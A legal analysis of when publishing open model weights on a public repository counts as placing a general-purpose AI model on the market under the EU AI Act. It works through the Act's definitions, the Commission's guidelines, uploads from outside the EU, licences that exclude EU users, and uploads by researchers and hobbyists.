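# Open-weight uploads and "placing on the market" under the EU AI Act

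## The Act's wording, applied to a company in the EU

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning usable products such as chatbots or recruitment software. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many different systems. Large language models are the standard example.

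Some developers keep such a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish its weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, so that anyone can download and run the model. Developers usually put these "open weights" in a public repository, a website such as Hugging Face that hosts model files for download, mostly at no charge.

Under Chapter V, a model's provider must write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, have further duties, including evaluations and incident reports. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). None of these duties apply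 to a developer who never places a model on the EU market, so whether they apply to a developer who only publishes weights depends on whether the upload counts as "placing on the market".

### Three definitions

The answer depends on three linked definitions, whose official wording is on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", either for money or "free of charge". Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of the model "on the Union market". Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model, whether or not anyone pays, "in the course of a commercial activity" and "for distribution or use on the Union market".

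Put together, these give five conditions:

1. Someone supplies the model.
2. The supply is for distribution or for use.
3. It takes place on the Union market.
4. It happens in the course of a commercial activity.
5. It is the first such supply of that model.

If any of the five fails, the developer has not placed the model on the market.

### Which texts bind

The Act's articles are its binding part. Its recitals are the numbered explanations in the preamble. Authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals "do not bind on their own", according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to a 2026 amending law.

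The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have still less legal authority. In paragraph 9, the Commission acknowledges that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but says it will base its enforcement on them. Because only the Commission enforces Chapter V, a provider who disagrees with the guidelines would probably have to defend that view before the Court. The Court has not yet ruled on whether uploading a model places it on the market.

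The Act's first revision did not change the definitions in points 3, 9 and 10 of Article 3. That revision, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It rewrites the Article 3 definition of "safety component" and adds two definitions of company size, but does not change the articles on model providers' duties. A marked-up version of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the three definitions unchanged from 2024.

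It is slightly less clear whether the Commission has revised its guidelines. The European Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives one publication date, 18 July 2025. Another law firm's bulletin, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The content it describes matches the 2025 document, so the 2026 dates look like mistakes rather than evidence of a new edition.

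### A free upload that promotes a paid service

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a language model and uploads the weights to a public repository under its own name, free of charge. It hopes that some people who try the model will later pay for the company's hosted version or support contracts.

The company can place a model on the market without charging for it, because the Act's definitions of "provider" and "making available" both include the phrase "free of charge". The release must still be part of a "commercial activity", so a free upload with nothing commercial around it might fall outside the Act's wording. The Act does not define commercial activity, which makes this condition hard for universities and hobbyists to apply. The Lyon company's release is clearly commercial because it is meant to win customers for a paid service.

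Recital 97 lists "direct download" among the ways in which developers may place general-purpose models on the market, along with software libraries, application programming interfaces (APIs, through which customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers) and physical copies. The company might argue that uploading only leaves a file on a server, and that nobody has "supplied" anything until somebody downloads it, but the recital makes this argument hard to sustain. A model offered for download must still meet the other conditions for being placed on the market.

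Paragraph 53 of the European Commission's guidelines is more specific. Its examples of placing on the market include the first upload of a model to a "public catalogue, hub, or repository" from which users on the Union market can download it directly. On this reading, the upload places the model on the market even if nobody has downloaded it yet, so the duties run from the upload date. Paragraph 54 adds that all the examples require case-by-case assessment and must fit both the articles and the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 notice on how to interpret EU product law.

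Law firms have passed the Commission's example on to their clients, as BCLP does in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. BCLP is summarising the guidelines, so its agreement shows how practitioners advise but adds little independent support for the Commission's interpretation.

The other conditions are easily met. The model must be supplied for distribution or use, and either is enough. Downloaders can use it, and an open licence also lets them distribute it. A company in the EU that publishes a model on a site open to users across the EU is supplying the Union market in any ordinary sense of the words. Uploads from outside the EU are harder to classify.

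All this assumes that the model is general-purpose. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or produce images or video from text. That compute is roughly what it takes to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The rule has exceptions in both directions, depending on what the model can actually do. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, so Chapter V would not apply if the Lyon company had uploaded such a model.

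### The uploader and the host

Under Article 3(3), the provider is the actor that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The repository's servers deliver the file, but a host that stores other people's files does neither of these things, so it is not the provider. In paragraph 51 of its guidelines, the European Commission states that when one actor develops a model and uploads it to a repository that another actor hosts, the developer is the provider. A company that commissions a model from a contractor and then places it on the market itself is also the provider.

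EU product law usually has other roles for those who handle a product between its maker and its user, chiefly the importer and the distributor. The Act has both, but the wording published by the European Commission defines them only for AI systems. A distributor, for instance, is someone other than the provider or importer who "makes an AI system available on the Union market". The omission of models looks deliberate, since the neighbouring definition of authorised representative covers providers of both AI systems and general-purpose models. A repository that hosts bare weights is therefore neither an importer nor a distributor of them under the Act.

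A repository company is still the provider of any models it trains and publishes itself. Article 2(5) also leaves in place the Digital Services Act's separate liability rules for online intermediaries, so a host may face legal risks outside the AI Act.

### The argument from the open-source exemptions

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) also suggest, independently of the Commission's opinion, that open uploads can count as placing on the market. They exempt providers from some duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. These providers need not write the technical documentation or the information for companies building on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. None of these exemptions apply if the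 model has systemic risk.

Chapter V's partial exemption for open models suggests that releasing a model openly can count as placing it on the market. The Act defines a provider as someone who has placed a model on the market, so if open release could never count, it would create no obligations under Chapter V. Parliament and Council would then have had little reason to exempt open models from some of those obligations, and even less reason to specify that the exemption excludes open models with systemic risk.

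The exemptions for open-source providers in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) show that some openly released models are on the market in the legal sense, because otherwise the exemptions would apply to nothing. They don't show that all such models are. The exemptions would still make sense if the Act covered an upload by a company with something to sell but not an upload by a doctoral student.

A narrower objection is that the exemptions could apply to some companies even if uploading weights never counted as placing a model on the market. A company might publish a model's weights and also sell access to it through an API, in which case the API would place the model on the market. This combination is possible because the European Commission accepts in paragraph 88 that optional paid services can be offered alongside an exempt model. The structure of the Act alone therefore does not quite prove that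 an upload can be the act of placing, but Recital 97 also names direct download as a separate channel for placing a model on the market.

Article 2(12) excludes "AI systems released under free and open-source licences" from the Act, except for high-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems under the transparency rules of Article 50. It does not mention models. The drafters included models when they wanted to, since the exclusions for scientific research and pre-market testing in Article 2(6) and 2(8) cover "AI systems or AI models". The company also cannot argue that its weights are a system. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cite recital 97 for the rule that models are components and become systems only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

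Article 25(4), which the European Parliament and Council reworded in the 2026 Omnibus, takes the same approach. It requires suppliers of components to help the makers of high-risk AI systems comply, but exempts those who publish tools and components, "other than general-purpose AI models", under open-source licences. The legislature has not exempted open models, despite several chances to do so.

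### What counts as the first release

Only a model's first release on the EU market counts as placing it on the market, and for the Lyon company that may come before the upload. If the company opened an API to European customers in March and published the weights in June, it placed the model on the market in March, and its duties already applied when the weights appeared. The European Commission goes further in paragraph 53 and counts a model as placed on the market once a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for third parties. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "supply", and a court might not accept it. In either case, the later upload can still change which duties apply, since it may bring the company within the open-source exemption.

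Later versions are a more common problem, because developers usually go on to fine-tune the model (train it further on extra data), fix faults and publish compressed copies. In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the European Commission treats all these versions as one model if the original provider makes them or has them made. The model's life starts with the "large pre-training run", the main training run that builds its general capabilities, and whatever the provider develops from that run belongs to the same model. A version 1.1 that the company fine-tunes from version 1.0 is therefore not a new placing on the market, but a version 2 from a new pre-training run is.

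This is the Commission's interpretation, and the Act's articles do not require it. Recital 97 partly supports the opposite reading, since it says that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but the guidelines apply that sentence mainly to parties other than the original provider.

Someone outside the company who re-uploads an exact copy of the Lyon model is not its provider, because they did not develop it and are not making it available for the first time. Given how the Act defines distributors, they have no role under Chapter V. Someone who modifies the model before re-uploading it may become the provider of the modified version, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to paragraphs 62 and 63 of the guidelines. The European Commission's indicative threshold for this is a third of the original training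 compute. If the Lyon company used 10^24 FLOP, a modifier would have to use more than about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. Even then, the modifier's documentation has to cover only the modification. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the Commission describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional.

The deadline for compliance depends on when the model was first released. Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025 under Article 113 (consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). A company that first uploads a model after that date must comply from the start. Article 111(3) gives providers of models already on the market by that date until 2 August 2027. The Omnibus postponed several deadlines for high-risk systems but not this one.

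Because the notion of a model is broad, the transitional period can also cover later updates. Suppose the Lyon company uploaded its weights in June 2025 and published a fine-tuned update in November 2026. On the Commission's reading, the update is still the 2025 model, so the 2027 deadline applies to it. That deadline would not apply to a model from a new pre-training run, so Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) puts the definition of such a run next to its timeline for old and new models. A company that wants the later deadline for an updated model should be able to show which run the model came from.

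The Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026, after the duties took effect. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers only when those discussions fail.

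## Uploads from outside the EU, and licences that exclude EU users

Under any interpretation, the Lyon company supplied its model to the EU market, because it is based in the EU and published the model on a site open to users there. A developer outside the EU may upload the same kind of file to the same site without thinking about Europe.

In a recent example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its large language model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face on 4 November 2026. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot had already offered it through its apps and API. A company that runs such services and publishes the model behind them is clearly acting commercially, but it is less clear whether Moonshot's upload reached the Union market.

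### Where the provider is based

Under paragraph 1(a) of *Article 2*, the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, whether the provider is based inside or outside the EU. Moonshot therefore cannot avoid Chapter V just because it is Chinese. But the rule applies only if the model is placed on the Union market, so a Chinese developer that supplies only customers in China is outside the Act. The 2026 Omnibus seems to have left this rule unchanged, since its changes to Article 2 begin at paragraph 2 in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

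Article 2(1)(c) applies only to providers and deployers of AI systems (deployers are those who use an AI system in their work). It covers those in third countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If it also applied to models, Moonshot would come under the Act as soon as someone in Germany used a text that Kimi had written. The omission of models looks deliberate, because Article 2(1)(a) names both systems and models. The law firm Freshfields reads the two rules in the same way.

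If a firm in Singapore runs a chatbot on downloaded weights from Moonshot's Kimi and sends the chatbot's answers to clients in Germany, the firm may come under the Act as the chatbot's provider. But the use of those answers in Germany does not in itself make Moonshot the provider of a model on the Union market.

### Why the upload may not be Moonshot's first release

As with the Lyon company's API, Moonshot AI may have placed its model on the market before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 23 October that the model was available on Moonshot's website, in its coding product and through its API, with the weights to follow by 4 November. If customers in the EU could use any of these, Moonshot placed the model on the market in October at the latest. Its chatbot alone would be enough, because recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds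 it into its own AI system and makes that system available.

The relevant date may be earlier still. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that it trained the existing model further. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so K3.1 Pro would have been on the market since Moonshot first supplied Kimi K3 in the EU. On the Commission's approach, K3.1 Pro would not be a new model even though Moonshot used much more computing power for its post-training than for K3's.

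An upload determines whether a model has been placed on the EU market only if the developer has not already supplied the model there in another way. The rest of this analysis assumes the developer has not done so.

### When a worldwide download is "on the Union market"

The Act does not explain when an online supply reaches the Union market. For physical goods, customs offers a natural dividing line. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which governs how authorities check products on the market, defines "products entering the Union market" partly by the customs procedure that applies to them, but model weights do not go through customs procedures.

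That leaves two plausible readings. On the accessibility reading, an upload is on the Union market if people in the EU can download and use it. On the targeting reading, the developer must also direct its offer at the EU in some way.

The Act's wording favours the accessibility reading. Article 3(10) requires a supply for distribution or use on the Union market and has no condition about languages, currencies or the supplier's plans. A developer that offers a file worldwide also offers it to people in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes placing on the market as "the first availability on the Union market" and includes downloads. "Availability" is looser than the Act's "supply", and a file in an open repository is available in the EU.

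The repository example in paragraph 53 of the guidelines gives only limited support to the view that every public upload counts as placing on the market. It refers to a first upload "for direct download on the Union market", which could mean that people in the EU can download the file, or that the developer uploaded it so that they would. If every public upload counted, the words "on the Union market" would add nothing, although the European Commission may have included them only to match the other examples, nearly all of which mention the Union market. Paragraph 54 also requires the examples to fit the Blue Guide, whose passage on online sales uses a targeting test.

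Paragraph 59 is better evidence of the Commission's view. It treats the developer of a model that reaches the EU inside another company's product as the provider, unless the developer has clearly excluded the EU. A developer that neither seeks EU users nor excludes them therefore counts as the provider. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that only developers who seek EU users are supplying the EU market.

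#### The targeting test in EU product law

The targeting reading comes mainly from Article 6 of Regulation 2019/1020. Under that article, a product offered online counts as available on the Union market if the offer targets users there, meaning that the seller "directs, by any means, its activities to a Member State". The Blue Guide repeats this rule, and a recital to the regulation adds that it is not enough for the seller's website to be accessible in a Member State. The regulation also defines "making available" and "placing on the market" in almost the same words as the AI Act. If the words mean the same in both laws, a model uploaded for worldwide download is placed on the EU market only if the upload has some connection with the EU beyond being accessible there.

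Article 6 of the regulation does not apply to models directly, though. The regulation covers products that fall under the laws listed in its first annex. The AI Act's provision extending the regulation to AI systems, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, counts all such systems as products but does not mention models. Article 94 of the AI Act applies one of the regulation's rules, on procedural rights, to model providers. The drafters could have applied Article 6 to them in the same way, but did not.

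The rule's content is also a poor match for open-weight uploads. Article 6 concerns offers for sale, and nobody is selling weights that anyone can download for free. Under the article, a targeted offer counts, but untargeted offers are not expressly excluded. The recital on websites fills that gap, but recitals are not legally binding.

Even if the test applied, it would be hard to use. Authorities decide case by case whether an offer targets the EU, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the Market Surveillance Regulation 2019/1020*. Baker McKenzie's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the new responsible economic operator requirement* lists some of the factors: the language for ordering, the means of payment and the areas the seller dispatches goods to. A free download involves no order, payment or dispatch. An authority would have to look for indirect signs, such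 as paid access priced in euros, documentation in German or a sales team that approaches European companies. Documentation in English would prove little, because developers worldwide write in English.

#### The Court's case law

The Court of Justice set out its best-known targeting test in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), which concerned consumer contracts. EU jurisdiction rules give consumers special protection, including the right to sue at home, if a trader "directs" its activities to their country. The Court held that there must be signs that the trader intended to do business with consumers there, and that a website they can open is not enough by itself. Such signs include the use of another country's language or currency, telephone numbers with an international code, and paying for search results to reach foreign customers.

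The judgment is a good guide to Article 6 of Regulation 2019/1020, which also uses the word "directs", but a weaker guide to the AI Act's definition, which does not use it. The jurisdiction rule also has a different purpose from Chapter V of the AI Act. It protects traders from lawsuits in countries where they never looked for customers, while Chapter V is meant to inform companies that build on a model and to control the risks the model creates. A downloaded model can create the same risks whether or not its developer wanted European users.

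The Court has applied different tests to websites in different cases. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it applied a targeting test to online offers of trade-marked goods located outside the EU. In *Pinckney* (2013), a copyright case, it held that a national court could have jurisdiction simply because people in its country could access the content. The Court could therefore find precedents for either reading of the AI Act.

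The disagreement matters little for a developer that sells to European customers, because its upload would probably satisfy both tests. It does matter for a company in Seoul that trains a Korean-language model, documents it in Korean and does business only in Korea. When this company uploads the weights to Hugging Face, it places the model on the Union market under the accessibility reading but not under the targeting reading. Given paragraph 59, the Commission will probably enforce something close to the accessibility reading. The company would still have a serious argument before the Court, especially since the Commission itself refers providers to the Blue Guide.

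### Licences that exclude the EU

Some developers have tried to use licences to keep their models off the Union market. For this to work under paragraph 59 of the European Commission's guidelines, the developer must have excluded the model's distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover integration into AI systems intended for the EU.

Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 restrict EU users' rights to the multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. The *USE POLICY* for Llama 3.2 withholds the main licence rights from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies whose principal place of business is there. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to follow this policy, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same clause. Both use policies make an exception for end users of products that contain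 the models.

The licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator from the Chinese technology company Tencent (2025), is much stricter. According to its heading, it does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It grants rights only for the rest of the world and prohibits anyone from using, modifying or distributing the model in those three places. The prohibition also covers the images the model generates and other models that developers train to imitate it.

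The two sets of terms lead to different answers in four common situations:

| Does the licence permit this? | Meta, Llama multimodal models | Tencent, HunyuanImage 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A company based in the EU builds a product with the model | No | No |
| A company based outside the EU has staff in its EU office work with the model | Yes | No |
| A company based outside the EU sells a product containing the model in the EU | Yes | No |
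| A customer in the EU uses that product | Yes | No |

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that non-EU companies may distribute products containing the models in the EU under their normal global practices. Meta's clause therefore depends on where the licensee is based, whereas paragraph 59 concerns where people distribute and use the model. Because Meta expressly allows this distribution, its exclusion almost certainly falls short of the Commission's standard. Once such a product goes on sale in the EU, the Commission would treat Meta as the provider of the model inside it.

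This could also affect Meta's deadline. Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, early enough for the 2027 deadline if the models were on the Union market by August 2025. A developer cannot argue both that its licence kept a model off the Union market and that the model was there early enough to qualify for the extra time. Unless Meta had supplied the models in the EU in some other way, the deadline would depend on when the first product containing each model arrived there.

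Tencent's exclusion probably meets the standard. The licence has no clause specifically about integration into systems for the EU, but its prohibition covers any part of the model, so it covers weights inside an app. People who receive the model as part of a finished product are exempt from the licence's section on distribution, which might cause some doubt, but the prohibition on use outside the permitted territory is in a separate section and still applies to them.

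A licence's exclusion of EU users applies only to the releases under that licence. In April 2026, Tencent released *Hy3 preview*, a language model, under a Tencent community licence. It later released the full version of Hy3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. VentureBeat reported in *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* that this removed the preview's geographical restrictions. Tencent now promotes Hy3 on developer platforms around the world, and it can no longer rely on the licence to keep that model off the Union market.

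### One model, one app and two possible providers

Suppose a developer in Toronto uploads a model's weights, and another firm builds them into a translation app that it sells in Germany. The firm is the provider of the app, which is an AI system. Who counts as the model's provider depends on where the firm is based and on the developer's licence.

If the firm is in Milan and the licence does not exclude EU users, the developer has made the model available to a company on the Union market. Under paragraph 57 of the guidelines, the developer has therefore placed the model on the market and is its provider.

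If the firm is in Singapore, paragraphs 58 and 59 apply, unless the upload already placed the model on the Union market. The European Commission considers the model to be placed there once the app goes on sale in Germany. The Toronto developer is then the model's provider, even if it has never heard of the app, unless the licence contains an effective exclusion. In that case, the Singapore firm becomes the provider of both the model and the app. A clause like Meta's would leave the developer responsible, because it permits the Singapore firm to sell the app in Germany.

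The guidelines do not address the case where a firm in Milan downloads the model in breach of an exclusion. The Commission would probably treat this case like that of the Singapore firm, since in both the developer has refused to supply the model for use in the EU.

These results are difficult to derive from the Act. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the Singapore firm has done neither. As the provider, it would have to publish a summary of training data that it may never have seen. Treating the Toronto developer as the provider is also hard to justify, because the Singapore firm brought the model to Germany. Recital 97's rule on integration concerns only a provider's own systems, but the Commission has extended it to systems that other companies build.

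The Commission says it wants all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply with the Act. Ordinary product law helps ensure compliance by placing separate duties on EU companies that import products from manufacturers abroad. The Act has no equivalent role for importers of models, so the Commission has had to assign the provider's duties either to the developer or to the firm that builds the app. A court might accept this as necessary to make Chapter V work, or it might hold that only the legislature can fill the gap.

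### Whether a licence can keep a model off the market

One objection is that a licence does not stop anyone from downloading a file. Tencent's licence lists pages for HunyuanImage 3.0 on Hugging Face and GitHub, and unless the company restricts access to them, someone in Madrid can download the weights as easily as someone outside the EU. If people in Madrid then use the model, it seems artificial to claim that it never reached the Union market.

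Article 3(10) concerns what the developer supplies "for distribution or use on the Union market". A developer that forbids people to use its model in the EU is arguably not supplying it for that purpose, even if some people ignore this. Similarly, a manufacturer that sells radios only in Japan does not place them on the Union market when a tourist brings one home to Madrid. The European Commission appears to accept this reasoning, since a footnote to the exclusion rule in paragraph 59 refers to Article 3(10). Paragraph 59 does not require developers to block downloads from EU addresses.

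This means the Commission does not apply the accessibility reading strictly. If a model were on the Union market whenever people in the EU could download it, a licence term that excludes them without blocking the download would make no difference. The Commission's position seems to be that a model open to everyone is on the Union market unless its developer has clearly excluded the EU. However, paragraph 59 applies the exclusion only to models that arrive inside another firm's system, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that the exclusion also prevents the upload itself from counting under paragraph 53.

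The developer's conduct would still matter, because the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. An exclusion would be much less convincing if the developer advertised the weights to European companies or helped them install the model. If the developer sold EU customers access to the same model through an API, it would have placed the model on the market that way, whatever the licence for the weights prohibited.

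## Uploads by researchers, non-profits and hobbyists

Nearly all the developers discussed so far had something to sell, so they clearly supplied their models "in the course of a commercial activity". Many people who publish weights sell nothing. For example, a research group at a public university in Leuven posts a language model on Hugging Face under an open licence when it presents a conference paper about it, and a hobbyist in Porto trains and posts a model alone. Neither charges for downloads, but the Act also covers models supplied free of charge, so the lack of a price does not settle whether these uploads are commercial.

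This question does not arise for many hobbyists. An Nvidia H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, so a single one would need about eight years to reach 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough marker for a general-purpose model. Most hobbyists fine-tune a model that a company has trained, and use far too little computing power to become providers of the modified model. The Porto hobbyist is an exception because that model is general-purpose and trained from scratch.

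### The Blue Guide's test

The Commission's Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context". Whether a context is business-related depends on the individual case, including how regularly the supplier provides such goods, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. The Blue Guide's list of factors ends with "etc.", so other facts can count too. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) quotes the passage. Hugging Face wrote it with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, according to MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025).

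Under the same passage, non-profit organisations can act commercially if they operate in a business-related context, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not "in principle" take place in such a context.

The Porto hobbyist matches the wording of this exception almost exactly, as long as the uploads stay occasional. The exception might no longer apply if the hobbyist released a new version every month, collected sponsorship and used the models to attract freelance work.

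The carve-out does not mention universities, so the general test applies to the Leuven group. Its release is probably not commercial, because it has released one model, alongside a paper, and wants other researchers to check and extend its results. The nature of the product points the other way, since a general-purpose model is by definition suitable for building into many products and an open licence lets companies do so. But that is equally true of the hobbyist's model, so this factor cannot decide the matter alone.

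Other facts could make the university's release commercial, such as a spin-off company that sells services around the model, or an industrial partner that paid for the training so it could use the result. A laboratory inside a technology company would find it harder still to deny a business-related context, even if its researchers publish at the same conferences as the Leuven group.

It is difficult to say whether non-profits that publish models regularly are acting commercially. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, gives the example of foundations that receive millions from companies whose own business depends on the software. The Hugging Face guide names OLMo 2, from the Seattle non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as an open model whose provider must have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The guide uses the model to illustrate the open-source exemption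 and does not discuss whether the institute acts commercially, but the example suggests that non-profit releases can fall under the Act.

The Blue Guide does not bind the Court, and the Commission wrote it with ordinary products in mind. But the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models defer to it and to the Act's articles. So although the guidelines give a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing on the market, the upload must still be made in the course of a commercial activity.

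### Whether "commercial" includes professional research

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wernick and Meding (2026) argue that researchers who publish models with their papers can trigger the Act's duties. They consider "commercial activity" a very broad term that includes professional activity. On that reading, the Leuven group's upload would count as commercial activity because research is its members' job, but the Porto hobbyist would probably still be outside the Act.

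They argue that the Act should be read more broadly than ordinary product law because it protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Its definition of a provider includes public authorities and other bodies. Excluding public bodies as non-commercial would also defeat the purpose of the rules, they argue, because many high-risk AI systems are used in public administration. Finally, the Act's exception for personal, non-professional activity applies only to deployers, not to providers.

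The definition of a provider is good evidence that a university is not exempt from the Act merely because it is a public institution. But the definition covers only who can be a provider. Article 3(10) separately requires a commercial activity, and the definition does not show that everything a university publishes meets that requirement.

The argument about public administration is weaker for models than for systems. A public body can become the provider of an AI system by "putting it into service", which includes supplying it for the body's own use and does not require commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a public authority that builds a chatbot and puts it into service for its own use. A narrow reading of "commercial" would therefore leave the rules for such systems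 largely intact. Under Article 3(3), however, a model's developer becomes its provider only by placing it on the market, which requires a commercial activity.

The exception for deployers can support either side. The drafters may have wanted to exempt private individuals only when they use AI, not when they supply it. Or they may have seen no need for an exception for suppliers, because the word "commercial" already excludes most private individuals. They also chose different words, "non-professional" for deployers and "commercial" for suppliers. In its transparency guidelines, the European Commission interprets "professional" to include any occupational or freelance activity. A professor's research is clearly occupational but hard to call commercial.

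The Act's concern for fundamental rights is a reason to read an unclear term broadly, but not to ignore a condition in the definition. Fundamental rights also include freedom of science, under Article 13 of the EU Charter. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act already protects this freedom through its research exemptions. A court could still use the Charter to resolve doubts about "commercial activity" in researchers' favour.

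Hugging Face and its partners take the narrower view that the Act does not cover development outside a commercial activity. They add that sharing an open model on a repository without monetising it is not automatically commercial, though they call the exact limits "a somewhat open question". Hugging Face has an interest in this reading because it wants researchers to keep uploading, but the reading is closer to the wording of Article 3(10). If all professional activity were commercial, the commercial-activity condition would exclude hardly anyone except hobbyists.

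The Leuven group has less at stake in practice than Wernick and Meding suggest when they compare researchers' burdens with those of Meta or Google. If the group counts as a provider, it needs only the copyright policy and the training summary because its licence is open, unless the model has systemic risk. Wernick and Meding consider research organisations an unlikely priority for enforcement and worry more that cautious university lawyers will stop researchers from publishing.

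### What the research exemptions cover

Even if the university's upload is commercial, one of the Act's research provisions might exclude it. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which they were "specifically developed and put into service".

Wernick and Meding read this as covering the use of a model inside a research institution or by a research partner, but not its publication. They also doubt that uploading weights is part of research, because the Oxford English Dictionary defines research as systematic investigation. The dictionary is weak support, since other researchers often need the weights to check a paper's results, and major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish them. The words "put into service" are a better argument, but the Act defines putting into service only for AI systems, so it is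 unclear what a research group would have to do with a model that isn't part of a system to meet this condition.

The Commission seems to think that the exemption can still apply after publication. Paragraph 21 of its transparency guidelines describes researchers who "place on the market or put into service" a system to test whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. These researchers need not follow the transparency rules that would otherwise apply. However, they release the system for their own experiment, and the Commission adds that the rules apply if the same system is also put into service for other purposes.

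Downloaders can use an openly licensed model for any purpose, including commercial products, so it is hard for the Leuven group to show that science is the model's "sole purpose". Hugging Face and its partners read the exemption too broadly when they apply it to models whose development is "primarily aimed" at releasing a scientific artefact. Kostov (2026) points out that the words "sole purpose" separate scientific research from product-oriented research, and that the exemption can therefore seem too narrow to protect scientific freedom.

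The group could strengthen its argument under Article 2(6) by using a licence that permits only research. But the Commission does not consider such a licence open-source, so if the argument failed, the group would lose the open-source exemption and have to prepare all the documents required of a commercial provider.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Both provisions protect the Leuven group while it trains and tests its model privately.

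Neither exclusion determines whether the group's upload places the model on the market. If it does, both exclusions end at that moment; otherwise, the group can continue its research under them after the upload. The group therefore can't argue that either exclusion exempts publication without assuming that publication is not placing on the market, which is the point in dispute.

Recital 109 is more useful to both uploaders. It says people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes need not comply with the duties of model providers, though it encourages voluntary compliance. It mentions scientific research separately from non-professional activity, which suggests that the drafters wanted to spare professional researchers too. A recital cannot create an exemption that the articles lack, but the Court could use this one to interpret "commercial activity" narrowly.

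The legal scholar Michèle Finck has criticised this part of the Act in the article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) and in a commentary on the Act (2026). Wernick and Meding cite Finck's view that the scientific exemption is precarious in practice and that commercial activity is hard to assess when very different partners collaborate. For example, a university, a public funder and a company may contribute to one model for different reasons. Like Finck, Wernick and Meding want the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation.

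In its proposal for the 2026 Omnibus, the Commission recognised a need for guidelines on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), mainly because of medical AI. When it described its plans for guidance in 2026, it also noted that stakeholders had asked for more detail on the research exemptions. It does not appear to have published dedicated guidelines by early December 2026. The transparency guidelines from July give each provision one paragraph, and their only worked example is the conversational system.

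### The Cyber Resilience Act and open repositories

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law from 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. inno3 describes its definitions of "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" as materially identical to the AI Act's. The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, however, are much clearer about how these terms apply to open-source developers.

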